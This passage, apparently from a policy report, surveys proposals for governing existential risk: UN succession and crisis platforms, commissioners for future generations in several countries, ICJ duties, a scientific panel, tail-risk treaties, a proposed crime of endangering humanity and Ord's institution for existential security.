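### What the next Secretary-General has said

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and the UN has not chosen his successor. In the Security Council's tenth informal poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, had 11 votes in favour and 4 against. According to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), two of the votes against her came from the Council's five permanent members, any of which can block a candidate. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had only 8 votes in favour, but only one permanent member voted against her.

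Grynspan has talked about early warning, mostly in connection with war. 1 for 8 Billion's *Policy Profile*, which several charities and research groups wrote for a campaign about the selection, reports that she wants early-warning systems based on data and risk analysis assisted by AI. She regards systematic human rights violations as the most reliable early sign of conflict. That may well be true of civil wars, but watching for such violations would not help anyone spot a supervolcano or a laboratory accident. The profile covers nine policy areas, and catastrophic risk as a whole is not one of them.

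Grynspan's view of Article 99, which lets the Secretary-General bring a threat to the Security Council, matters more. She calls it a last resort and would rather speak to the Council candidly and informally before a threat grows. Private talks may work better when two governments are close to war and neither wants to lose face, but they are less suitable for a danger that the public and every other government need to know about, such as an AI system its developers could not control.

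In *A New Vision for the United Nations*, Grynspan (2026) describes waning trust in the organisation as a crisis of faith. She also wants a structural solution to the UN's financial crisis and says that cuts alone are not enough. Steadier funding would do more for foresight than another declaration, but only states can provide that funding.

The delay exposes a weakness in the Emergency Platform. Guterres's plan relied on one official to decide when a crisis was serious enough, whom to invite and when to stop. If a global shock struck in early January, that official might be a caretaker with little authority. A better plan would name a deputy and let a group of member states convene the platform too.

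### Which of the six functions the UN now performs

Across risks, the UN is best at foreseeing dangers, though its work there is still not strong. The Futures Lab spreads methods for thinking about the future, and the Scientific Advisory Board can alert the Secretary-General to new technologies. In the Pact, states supported foresight mainly as a skill to help the UN carry out its existing mandates. They did not ask any team to search continually for dangers that could end civilisation.

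The UN's assessment of risk is weaker. Guterres proposed a global risk report every five years, and the UN has published one more often than that, but the report is still a survey of perceptions. The UN can warn governments through this report and the Secretary-General's speeches, but without an agreed threshold, a warning about existential risk competes with all the UN's other warnings.

Nobody at the UN coordinates prevention across hazards. Under the Trusteeship Council proposal, the Council could at least have compared hazards and advised governments on where more effort was needed, but states did not replace that proposal with another. The UN is only slightly better at preparing to respond. It has long experience of humanitarian emergencies, and the task team now has a map of who does what, but the UN still has no agreed procedure for a crisis that overwhelms several agencies at once.

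No one is accountable for the total risk either. At the 2028 review, states can ask the Secretary-General's office whether it considered approaches to complex global shocks, and it will be able to say yes. But they have not assigned anyone to tell them whether an existential catastrophe has become more or less likely since 2024.

The next Secretary-General could improve the response without waiting for states. The instruction to stay "within existing authorities" allows the Secretary-General to convene a crisis group, as Guterres did in 2022, and to prepare for it better. The office could publish the conditions under which it would convene a group, keep a list of staff whom agencies had agreed to lend, and run an exercise every year, starting with a worldwide harvest failure.

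## Can an official who speaks for future generations fill the gap?

Guterres also wanted to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations, who would speak at the UN for people not yet born. Several countries have tried giving an official or a parliamentary committee a similar job. If any of them had taken on reducing existential risk, it would be a model for the rest.

### The argument for a representative

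The argument for such an official is that an existential catastrophe would harm future people far more than the living, but governments neglect future people because they cannot vote. Someone in government should therefore speak for them. Day (2024) directly links this argument to existential risk in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’...*, a UN University paper on global governance. The paper starts from Ord's 1 in 6 estimate of existential risk and argues that governments answer to the living but enjoy "near absolute impunity towards the future".

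The first step is difficult because the people whom extinction would deprive of a life would never exist. In *Representing Future Generations*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) discusses a related puzzle, the non-identity problem. A wasteful energy policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people born later would not have existed under a better policy. They therefore can't complain that the wasteful one made them worse off. Thompson concludes that a representative would have to defend "something like the value of human flourishing in the future" instead of the claims of particular people. That would also cover extinction, but it would make the official an advocate for a value, an unusual role for a political representative.

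The second step is true but explains only part of the neglect. An engineered pandemic would also kill today's voters, and they have not demanded much protection from one.

The third step assumes that an official can know what future people want. Thompson points out that we can't be confident they will want national parks or need renewable fuels, though they surely won't want toxic chemicals and chronic disease. He therefore proposes that the representative protect only future citizens' ability to make their own decisions together. This role suits existential risk unusually well, since extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent tyranny would each destroy that ability. An official working on these dangers would need to know less about what future people want than one advising on housing.

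It is harder to say who would hold the official to account. Future people, unlike voters, cannot choose a representative, give instructions or vote the representative out. Danielle Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, suggests relying on careful selection, as people do with judges and nannies. She also describes a proposal by the philosopher Kristian Ekeli to give every citizen a second vote, for members who would hold 5% of the seats in parliament on behalf of future people. A qualified majority of these members could delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election. But they would be accountable to living voters, and a candidate could win by promising that protecting future people required no sacrifices.

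Zwarthoed discusses one more objection, the "Münchhausen problem", presumably named after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. If people already care about future generations, they don't need a special official, and if they don't care, they won't appoint a good one. She replies that an official can change what people pay attention to. The survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber gives this some support, because more respondents judged extinction uniquely bad when prompted to consider its long-term consequences.

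### Two offices that lost their power

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in March 2001 and put Shlomo Shoham, a judge, in charge. The law, reproduced in the Knesset's *Commission For Future Generations* (2016), required parliamentary staff to send him every bill. Committees had to invite him to debate any bill he considered important for future generations, and had to attach a summary of his opinion. He could also demand documents from ministries, local authorities and state companies.

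Shoham's greatest power was to delay legislation, because committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), he seldom used it, and mostly behind the scenes, because it risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". The commission ended in 2006 after one term. Members of the Knesset objected to its cost and thought it had too much authority to interfere in their work. They also controlled its budget, so they could decide whether Shoham continued even though he criticised their bills.

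The job did not cover global catastrophe. The law listed 12 fields, including the environment, health, demography and technology, but not defence or disasters. Shoham worked on subjects such as the Mediterranean coast, water shortages and pensions. A committee could have added extinction to the list, but ministers could withhold information that might endanger state security, which would surely have included information about the nuclear weapons that Israel is widely believed to have.

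Five Knesset members tried to revive the idea in the *Future Generations Commission Bill* (2021), which did not become law. The bill defined future generations as people not yet born who would one day be part of Israel's population. Even a powerful commission would therefore have represented only the future of a country with about 0.1% of the world's people.

Hungary's parliament elected its first commissioner for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He had the same rank as the country's other ombudsmen and could investigate complaints and press authorities to stop environmental damage. The constitution that took effect in 2012 replaced the separate ombudsmen with a single one and made the commissioner for future generations a deputy. The deputy can still investigate, but has to persuade the chief ombudsman to take a case to the Constitutional Court. The job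 is still mainly environmental. According to Zwarthoed, candidates need a law degree and an excellent academic record on the environment. These requirements would exclude most experts on pandemics or AI.

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill infer from Israel and Hungary that powerful institutions of this kind are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. Israel supports this fairly well. Hungary is weaker evidence, because Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the whole constitution and curbed many other independent bodies too.

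### Offices that have lasted

Wales has the most admired commissioner for future generations. Its 2015 Well-being of Future Generations Act requires public bodies to consider the long term and work towards seven goals, such as a healthier and a more equal Wales. The commissioner has about 20 staff and a budget of roughly £1.6 million a year, and can review how a public body makes decisions and recommend changes. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to the same end. The commissioner cannot fine anyone or block a decision.

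In the best-known case, the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost about £1.4 billion. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019 but also cited the cost and damage to protected wetlands, so it is hard to tell how much difference she made.

Evaluations of the office are mixed. *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (Kopča, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, reports that the researcher von Knebel rated nine institutions from 0 to 5, with Wales highest at 4.1 and Israel at 1.5. Von Knebel averaged seven qualities, including power, impartiality and longevity, but could not identify what each institution had changed. Because longevity counts, an institution that parliament has abolished automatically loses points. The Auditor General for Wales, who checks whether public bodies follow the Act, concluded in 2025 that the Act had produced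 good examples but not the change across the whole public sector that its supporters intended.

None of the seven goals mentions extinction or global catastrophe. The closest is "a globally responsible Wales", under which public bodies should consider whether their actions could contribute to well-being worldwide. A commissioner could cite this goal to question the safety of a Welsh laboratory. But the British government decides on nuclear weapons and most AI policy, and the Act does not bind British ministers.

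Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary MPs, who respond to the government's report on the future once each parliamentary term and study new technologies. Kopča questions whether the committee represents future generations at all, because it aims to promote long-term interests. This modest aim has probably helped the committee last, since it gives MPs a role instead of subjecting them to an outside critic. The committee could study human extinction but has no duty to, and it has mostly dealt with technology and the future of Finnish society.

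Another problem is that these institutions rarely specify whom they serve. Fodor (2013), in *Institutional representation of future generations*, studied four national bodies and found that none worked with a precise definition of "future generations". The definition strongly affects priorities. An official thinking of today's grandchildren will reasonably work on pensions and public debt. Officials can do little about the pensions of people living a thousand years from now, but they can help ensure that those people exist by reducing the risk of human extinction.

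The European Commission has focused on the nearer future. On 4 March 2026 it adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, under Glenn Micallef, the commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) describes the strategy's three pillars as better policymaking, fair opportunities in areas such as housing and health care, and support for regions in decline. The Commission will check major proposals for their effects on young people and develop an index of fairness between generations. Tilbury does not mention extinction or global catastrophe in her account of the strategy. The Commission handles disasters separately, under a preparedness strategy it adopted a year earlier.

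### Three attempts at the UN

Before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, Malta proposed that the UN appoint a guardian for future generations, who would argue their case wherever international decisions might affect them. States did not take up the idea.

Campaigners tried again before the 2012 Rio+20 conference. The first draft of the conference's agreement included a promise to consider creating an ombudsperson or high commissioner for future generations. Negotiators removed that promise and instead asked the Secretary-General for a report on the needs of future generations. The post would have promoted sustainable development, so engineered pandemics and AI would probably not have been among its priorities.

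In September 2024, states adopted the Declaration on Future Generations with the Pact for the Future. They promised in the declaration to take the interests of their descendants into account. They also "took note" of Guterres's proposal for an envoy, which does not commit them to anything. A few weeks later Guy Ryder, a senior UN official, said Guterres intended to make the appointment "in the coming weeks".

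In June 2025, however, the UN's budget committee refused to fund the post. Officials finished the job description the next month, but the UN's online tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, then listed the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's reforms and financial situation. Tilbury found that the post was still empty in August 2026. She also describes some less visible progress, such as a group of supportive governments led by Jamaica and the Netherlands, and plans for a network of staff across the UN who would encourage long-term thinking. States will review the Declaration in 2028.

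Tilbury, who was Gibraltar's commissioner for future generations, blames the delay on a lack of money and clear responsibility. Money may be the easier problem. The School of International Futures' *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* calls for philanthropists to fund the envoy. That would avoid the budget committee, but an envoy who is supposed to think centuries ahead would depend on donors who could stop paying.

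The School of International Futures summarises the envoy's job description as helping governments apply the Declaration, connecting it to UN negotiations on critical global issues, and promoting it within the UN. The United Nations University suggested that the envoy might also advise governments on "stronger responses to large-scale risks". That would be useful, but it would be one of many possible activities, and the envoy would have no power to make a government respond.

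### Could stronger institutions do better?

John and MacAskill think a single spokesperson is too weak a remedy. They trace political short-sightedness to poor information about the future, weak motivation and institutions that reward quick results, and propose four reforms to address these causes:

1. Research institutes inside government would study long-term trends and the likely effects of policies.
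2. A permanent assembly of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot for about two years and well paid, would advise on behalf of future generations.
3. Legislators would have to publish a "posterity impact statement" for any bill with significant effects beyond the next few years. Harm in the distant future would count as much as harm today, and legislators might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the damage they expected.
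4. In the longer run, an upper house of parliament would represent only future people, and could block any law.

John and MacAskill consider the first three practical now and the fourth speculative. Impact statements could make a parliament consider, for example, whether funding research on dangerous viruses would raise the risk of extinction. But only a bill triggers a statement, and much existential risk persists because nobody has proposed the laws that would reduce it. Research institutes could look for those laws. But purely advisory bodies are vulnerable too, as John and MacAskill's own example shows. The US Office of Technology Assessment produced some 750 studies, and most congressional staff found them useful, but Congress closed it in 1995.

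Decades later, officials would set the pensions of the upper house's members according to how well their decisions had turned out. In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, John proposes similar retrospective accountability for assemblies of young people. This might work for public debt or the climate, where the results are visible, but it would work badly for existential risk. A catastrophe might leave nobody to adjust the pensions, and if none happened, officials could hardly tell whether the members' decisions had helped. Suppose the members cut the chance of a catastrophe over 30 years from 3% to 1%. Without their work, there would still have been a 97% chance that nothing happened.

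Mike Gregory and Kritika Maheshwari object to the whole approach on democratic grounds, though they mainly target a later defence of it by Andreas Schmidt and Jacob Barrett. They argue that institutions serious about the far future would need to be permanent, make irreversible decisions, rely on experts, resist public pressure and put future people first. But democracy depends on regular elections and on each generation's freedom to change course. If people in 2025 required a 90% majority to alter rules on AI safety, people in 2075 who thought the rules mistaken could be stuck with them.

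A reader replied that these features might be desirable for the long term but not necessary, because a policy that an ordinary majority can repeal still does some good. The reply seems right about the first three reforms, which are all advisory or procedural. The objection is stronger against the upper house, which could overrule elected members indefinitely. But the freedom to change course is also a reason to prevent existential catastrophes, since nobody can vote to reverse one.

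*Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform* raises the more practical worry that officials who speak for billions of future people could make harmful mistakes with great confidence, as experts did in the twentieth century. Many experts then wrongly predicted that a growing population would run out of resources, and their warnings inspired mass sterilisation in India and coercive population control in China. This is a good reason to keep such officials from acting on their forecasts alone, and to have other experts check those forecasts.

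### A voice without a mandate

None of these officials has had a mandate over existential risk. At most they have been able to speak out, and they have done so mainly about the environment, public services and economic fairness. Legislators could add extinction to a commissioner's remit in one sentence, but the commissioner would also need access to secret information about weapons, laboratories and AI, and some way to make departments act. The job would then be more like that of the chief risk officer whom Ord and colleagues proposed for Britain than that of a representative.

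A British commissioner for future generations could still be valuable alongside such an officer. Every year, the commissioner could ask the Cabinet Office to estimate the total existential risk and to explain in public why the National Risk Register has no scenario for a nuclear miscalculation by Britain itself. The Cabinet Office would have to reply, but it would still decide what went into the register.

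## What would a new treaty or institution for existential risk look like?

A treaty could oblige governments to act on what a commissioner for future generations learns by questioning them. States could base it on existing international law, which already forbids them to cause serious harm to one another.

### The duties states already have

Some rules bind states without a treaty, because states generally follow them and accept them as law. One such customary rule is that a state must not let activities under its control seriously harm other countries. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, confirmed that the rule also protects areas outside any country, such as the high seas.

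The judges said in the same opinion that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but they could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. They agreed unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and complete the negotiations.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the duty to disarm in 2014. It filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges dismissed those three cases too, because they found that no legal dispute had existed between the countries when the Marshall Islands sued. (They split 8 to 8 on Britain, and the court's president broke the tie.)

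The ICJ went further in its 2025 opinion on climate change, unanimously finding an "obligation to prevent significant damage to the environment" and a duty to cooperate in good faith, according to UNRIC's *Climate*. The obligation applies as soon as there is a risk of significant harm. Mondaq's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* explains that it sets a stringent standard of care and also binds states that never joined the climate treaties. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* adds that states owe it to the international community as a whole, so a country can object even if others are in more danger.

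A duty with these features would suit existential risk well. But the opinion is about the climate and the environment, and nobody knows whether the ICJ would apply the same reasoning to an engineered virus or an AI system that its developers could not control.

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argues that a state holds power over its territory partly in trust for people elsewhere. Its officials should therefore consider how their decisions affect foreigners, and avoid harming them when this would place little burden on the state. Under this view, a planner who now counts only British lives would have to give some weight to other lives too, but could still put British lives first. States have not accepted this as a general rule of law.

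Even a clear duty would leave the institutional gap open. Suppose a country suffering from heatwaves starts spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, warns that once a thick layer of particles was in place, stopping the spraying for more than a few months would make the world warm very fast. The country has a duty to take care not to harm others, but it could reply that it was spraying to limit the harm from climate change. No institution has the job of checking its plans or ordering a pause. Rhodes and Kemp think customary law is unlikely to deter even small field tests.

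The climate opinion is not binding. In May 2026 the General Assembly welcomed it as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", according to IISD's *UN initiates follow-up to ICJ opinion on climate change*. UN News' *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026) reports a vote of 141 to 8 with 28 abstentions. The United States had lobbied against the resolution, and its sponsors toned it down under pressure from major emitters, according to The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026).

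States could ask the ICJ what they owe each other on existential risk, as they did on climate change. The climate opinion took a little over two years from the General Assembly's request, and Vanuatu, a country of about 300,000 people, led the campaign for it. A similar opinion would not give anyone a mandate, but it would cost little and would make it harder for officials to say that the matter was not their responsibility.

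### A scientific panel

The least ambitious new institution would only study the risks. *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2019) proposes a permanent technical body that would publish independent reports on global catastrophic risks, with a subgroup for each risk. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments created in 1988 and whose early reports helped lead to the climate convention of 1992.

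The IPCC produces a report in four stages:

1. Experts draft an outline, and the member governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The scientists who lead the panel choose among them, but the panel doesn't pay them.
3. The authors assess published research and write a draft. Other experts comment on it, then experts and governments comment on a second draft, and the authors have to respond to every comment. The 234 authors of the 2021 volume on physical science cited more than 14,000 papers and dealt with about 78,000 comments.
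4. Government delegates approve the summary line by line in a meeting with the authors, who can reject changes that contradict the full report. Governments accept the full report without editing it.

The last stage is slow and often runs through the night, but it makes the summary hard for any government to disown. The process is also cheap because the authors are unpaid. The IPCC's central budget is usually below 10 million Swiss francs a year.

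Much of this would not work for existential risk as a whole. The IPCC relies on published research, but governments and companies keep secret much of what matters about nuclear launch procedures, biodefence laboratories and unreleased AI models. Open review could also be dangerous, because a careful account of how to build an extinction-level pathogen could help someone do it. The IPCC also bases its stated confidence on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees, but for a disaster that has never happened, there might be only a handful of papers that all rest on the same guess.

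Line-by-line approval of the summary would cause the most trouble, because the governments that create much of the risk would be editing it. In 2014, delegates approving an IPCC summary removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income. Nuclear-armed states would probably remove a sentence about their own arsenals.

A panel on existential risk would therefore need a different procedure. It could publish without government approval, as the UN's scientists on nuclear war are due to do in 2027. A few members with security clearance could check the public findings against secret evidence. The panel could also build on the work of separate UN panels on the climate, the effects of nuclear war and AI. None of these compares its risk with the others', so a small group could put their findings on a common scale, add the missing hazards and publish a range for the total risk.

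Lopez-Claros and colleagues want the body to use insurance industry methods. These methods suit eruptions and asteroids better than engineered pandemics, because insurers rely largely on data about past losses.

### An office inside the UN

The Global Priorities Project collected more than 100 ideas at three workshops in Oxford and Helsinki and recommended three. Two concern single hazards: rules for research on solar geoengineering, and international exercises for engineered pandemics. The third is to build international support for reducing existential risk, and its most ambitious option is a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction.

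The office would start as a small team in an existing agency, such as the UN's disaster-risk office. It would support research, connect that research with the UN bodies that deal with risky activities, and alert the rest of the UN if a new danger appeared. It could also deal with cases where reducing one risk adds another, a task Rhodes and Kemp suggest for a UN-wide coordinating body. Solar geoengineering, for example, might make extreme warming less likely but add a danger of its own.

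An office of ten people might cost two or three million dollars a year. It would have no power over governments, and the Global Priorities Project recognised that creating it could make things worse, because other agencies might conclude that existential risk was no longer their problem even though the new office could do little about it. The office would also have to compete for money and argue with older agencies over responsibilities. The Global Priorities Project thought it might need a member state to champion it, which is even more likely now that the UN is short of money.

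### Treaties that tighten when a warning comes

Rhodes and Kemp found that climate agreements deal with average outcomes and neglect unlikely but much worse ones, known as tail risks. They suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", under which states would agree in advance to act much faster if scientists detected an early sign of catastrophe. They do not set out a design, but the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water towards Europe, shows how one might work. If it collapsed, northern Europe would cool sharply and tropical rains would shift. A treaty could contain these terms, with invented numbers:

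1. Measurement. An independent group of oceanographers publishes a yearly estimate of the chance that the circulation will pass the point of no return within 30 years.
2. Trigger. The estimate exceeds 10% two years in a row, so that one faulty instrument cannot set off the response.
3. Response. Within six months, each member doubles the rate at which it cuts emissions, from 3% to 6% a year. Grain exporters start putting 2% of each harvest into a shared reserve.
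4. Release. The extra duties end once the estimate has stayed below 5% for three years.

Cutting emissions by 3% a year reduces them by 26% in a decade, and cutting them by 6% a year reduces them by 46%. Monitoring would cost little, but the response would be extremely expensive. Global emissions fell by only about 5% in 2020, when Covid-19 stopped much of the world's travel, and members would have to make larger cuts than that every year.

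States accepted a similar rule in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. A two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, and the change binds every member without further ratification. Under a tail risk treaty, a measurement would trigger the change instead of a vote.

Designers can easily choose the wrong measurement, though. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank created a fund for poor countries facing outbreaks, with insurance worth up to $500 million. The Global Priorities Project thought the fund could also help with engineered pandemics if its designers defined the trigger for payouts broadly enough, but they defined it narrowly. During the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, more than 2,200 people died, but the insurance paid nothing because too few of the deaths were in a second country.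 It paid out for Covid-19 only in spring 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. The World Bank closed the fund a year later.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested how people respond to warnings. They put 750 people into groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens, worth 50 pence each. In each of ten rounds, players could pay up to four tokens into a common account. If the group's total reached a threshold, players kept their remaining tokens; otherwise, they lost 90% of them.

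When players knew that the threshold was 100 tokens, every group reached it. When they knew it was 150, only 64% did. Other groups started with a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150, then learned halfway through that it was really close to 150. They paid in much more after the warning, but few reached 150:

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that paid in at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|
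| Exactly 150, from the start | 64% |
| Between 100 and 200, from the start | 28% |
| Between 135 and 165, after a warning halfway | 28% |
| Between 145 and 155, after a warning halfway | 36% |

The differences among the last three rows could easily be due to chance. The warning also came late. A group that had paid in 60 tokens by the halfway point needed another 90, and the rules allowed at most 100 more, so almost everyone had to pay the maximum in every remaining round.

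This is partly an argument for tail risk treaties. The players were free to decide how to react to the warning, but treaty members would have decided beforehand. Barrett's *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* finds in theory that countries can easily coordinate to avoid a catastrophe if they know exactly where the threshold lies and the benefits are high enough, but that coordination typically collapses if the threshold is uncertain. A treaty can't make nature's threshold clearer, but if it set its own trigger, each country would at least know exactly when it had to act and what it had to do.

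The main weakness is that a state can leave when its obligations become hard to meet. Canada was far from meeting its target under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, when it announced in 2011 that it was leaving. Members could make leaving harder by requiring a large deposit from each state that joins, or several years' notice from any that leaves. Either requirement would also make governments more reluctant to join.

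The warning could also come too late. Hurlstone and colleagues found that a warning produced a strong response only if it located the threshold to within about 10%, and scientists may not reach that precision until the climate is already very close to the threshold. Emissions cuts also work slowly, because about 40% of the peak concentration of carbon dioxide would still be in the air after 1,000 years. These delays are a good reason to include the grain reserve, which would help even if the circulation collapsed. There might be no early sign of an engineered pandemic, so a treaty of this type would mostly help with slower dangers.

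### A general treaty

In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues called for a treaty on risks to the future of humanity, modelled on earlier agreements on nuclear weapons and climate change. Axios wrote that such a treaty could at least draw more international attention to extreme risks. The treaty would probably be a framework convention, in which states first accept general duties and then negotiate a detailed protocol for each hazard.

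The lawyer Grant Wilson proposed a stricter version in 2013 for emerging technologies, including bioengineering and AI. His treaty would apply the precautionary principle, meaning that states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger. It would also set up a body of experts, require safeguards in laboratories and provide some oversight of scientific publications. Overseeing publications would be useful against engineered pandemics, but many scientists would resist it.

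Negotiators would first have to agree on which risks the treaty covers. *A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) counts a risk as globally catastrophic if it would probably harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of dollars. That definition would include Covid-19 and most financial crises, so members could spend all their time on familiar problems. A treaty limited to extinction and permanent collapse would keep members focused on existential risk, but might attract fewer of them.

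A general treaty on existential risk could produce regular meetings and reports while the risk kept growing. The climate convention is a precedent. Nearly every country has joined, its secretariat has a core budget of about €40 million a year, and states have met almost every year since 1995. Yet global emissions from fossil fuels are over 60% higher than when states adopted the convention. A general treaty would also take time. According to the Global Priorities Project, states first discussed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986, and even this narrow rule took 12 years to come into force.

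Manfred Kohler, the founder of the Regulatory Institute, proposes an enforceable treaty in *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, published in The Regulatory Review. It would cover "urgent" existential risks, meaning those that are quickly becoming more expensive to reduce or are about to become unmanageable. A qualified majority of a panel would decide which risks are urgent. Each member would have to act against them on its own territory and ask for help if it couldn't manage alone. If a member refused, the others could take "all necessary lawful forms of action" to compel it.

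Kohler admits that this conflicts with existing law, because countries can't ignore the promises they made in other treaties. He therefore suggests adding an "existential risk sanction clause" to those treaties whenever states amend them. If a country with the clause in its trade agreements did nothing about an outbreak of a deadly engineered virus, its trading partners could suspend its benefits under those agreements. One large power could start inserting the clause without waiting for a general treaty.

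Since the 1990s the European Union has put similar clauses on human rights into most of its major agreements, and has used them mainly against poorer countries after coups or rigged elections. Kohler's clause would probably work the same way. It could get a small country to fix an unsafe laboratory, but few governments would suspend trade with the United States or China, where most of the leading AI developers are. A powerful country could also call something an existential risk as an excuse for sanctions. The panel's vote gives some protection against this in the general treaty, but a clause that one country inserted by itself would need an independent judge too.

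### A crime of endangering humanity

Treaties mostly bind states, but individuals decide to run a dangerous experiment or launch a missile. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon has proposed making some of these decisions an international crime, which she calls postericide. The crime would cover intentional or reckless conduct capable of causing the near-extinction of humanity. Prosecutors could act before anyone died, just as police can arrest a drunk driver who hasn't hit anybody.

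The natural place for such a trial is the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which costs its members around €200 million a year. The Global Priorities Project considered a similar crime in 2017 and did not recommend pursuing it. The court can prosecute only acts that people have committed against an identifiable group, so states would have to amend its statute. Several major countries, including the United States, Russia, China and India, have never joined. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa are seeking a comparable amendment on severe environmental destruction, which they proposed in 2024.

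A harder problem is deciding how much risk is criminal. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone kills 8,200 people in expectation, which sounds like a terrible crime. But experts might put the chance anywhere between one in a thousand and zero, and a court can't convict someone beyond reasonable doubt on one side's estimate. Prosecutors could probably win only extreme cases, such as one against a director who hid test results showing that a pathogen could escape.

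The threat of prison could also discourage people from reporting accidents. A laboratory that reported a leak would give the authorities evidence against its own staff, yet other countries most need early reports. The law could protect anyone who reported promptly, as aviation authorities often do for pilots who report their own mistakes. With that protection, the threat of prison might deter some recklessness, but it would not make anyone look for dangers or plan for them.

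### Ord's institution for existential security

The most ambitious and least detailed proposal is *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (Ord, 2022), an essay for the UN's *Human Development Report*. It describes what an institution would need to bring existential risk down and keep it low: foresight, trust, the ability to coordinate countries, and strong and lasting buy-in.

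For foresight, Ord wants the institution to use the best methods for estimating the probability of future events. Forecasters have become much better at predicting events a year or two ahead, where they soon learn whether they were right. They get no such feedback on existential risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts on the various hazards put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while people with outstanding forecasting records put it at 1%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The institution could still track nearer events that bear on the risk, such as how many companies can make a dangerous virus to order.

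The institution would need the trust of both the public and the elites of many countries, and Ord thinks it could learn from the IPCC's openness. That openness conflicts with the need for secrecy about the weapons and laboratories it would have to know about. The blog post that reprints the essay, *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, objects that trust must grow from communities upwards and that political elites can't supply it. Local support would certainly help, but community groups can't inspect military sites such as missile bases.

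Coordination is difficult because the burden falls unevenly even though every country benefits. A limit on frontier AI, for example, would require the United States and China to give up far more than Kenya. Ord does not propose a way to share the burden. One option is for countries that give up little to compensate those that give up more, as rich countries did under the Montreal Protocol when they paid poorer ones to replace ozone-destroying chemicals. This is harder to imagine for AI, because the countries to be compensated would be the two richest.

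Ord acknowledges that there is not enough buy-in now, since countries would have to give up some sovereignty. He compares the task to writing a constitution for humanity, and points out that some national constitutions have lasted centuries. But the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that a national constitution typically lasts only about 19 years. An institution with that lifespan would protect a tiny part of the future Ord has in mind, although its successors might keep the useful parts.

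Lopez-Claros and colleagues believe that only major changes to the UN Charter could permanently reduce global catastrophic risks to safe levels. They propose giving the General Assembly power to make law on peace and the environment. A new advisory assembly of 579 members, whom citizens would eventually elect, would represent people as well as governments. Each country would pay 0.1% of its national income, which would have raised $79.8 billion in 2017. That is about two-thirds more than the whole UN system received in 2015, including peacekeeping and aid. The plan has little chance of being adopted soon, since Russia and Argentina rejected even the Pact for the Future on grounds of sovereignty.

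### Which functions each proposal would perform

The table compares the proposals against the six functions of a responsible body. "One hazard" means that each danger would need its own treaty.

| | Foresee | Assess | Warn | Coordinate prevention | Prepare a response | Answer for the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing duties of states | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
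| Scientific panel | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Reports it, but isn't responsible for reducing it |
| UN office | Yes | Partly | Yes | Within the UN | Partly | No |
| Tail risk treaty | No | One hazard | One hazard | One hazard, after the trigger | One hazard | No |
| General treaty | Partly | Yes, with an expert body | Yes, with an expert body | Through later protocols | Through later protocols | Only if members must report on it |
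| Kohler's treaty and clause | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, by sanctions | Partly | No |
| Crime of endangering humanity | No | No | No | By deterrence | No | No |
| Ord's institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Ord does not specify to whom |

The last column is the weakest, even for the most ambitious proposals, but it would be one of the easiest to fix. A general treaty could require its chief official to appear before the members every year, give a range for the total existential risk, and explain what had changed since the last report. The official could say publicly that Russia's missiles had raised the total, but couldn't force Russia to dismantle any. Members could dismiss an official who did the job badly.

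### Whether it takes a crisis

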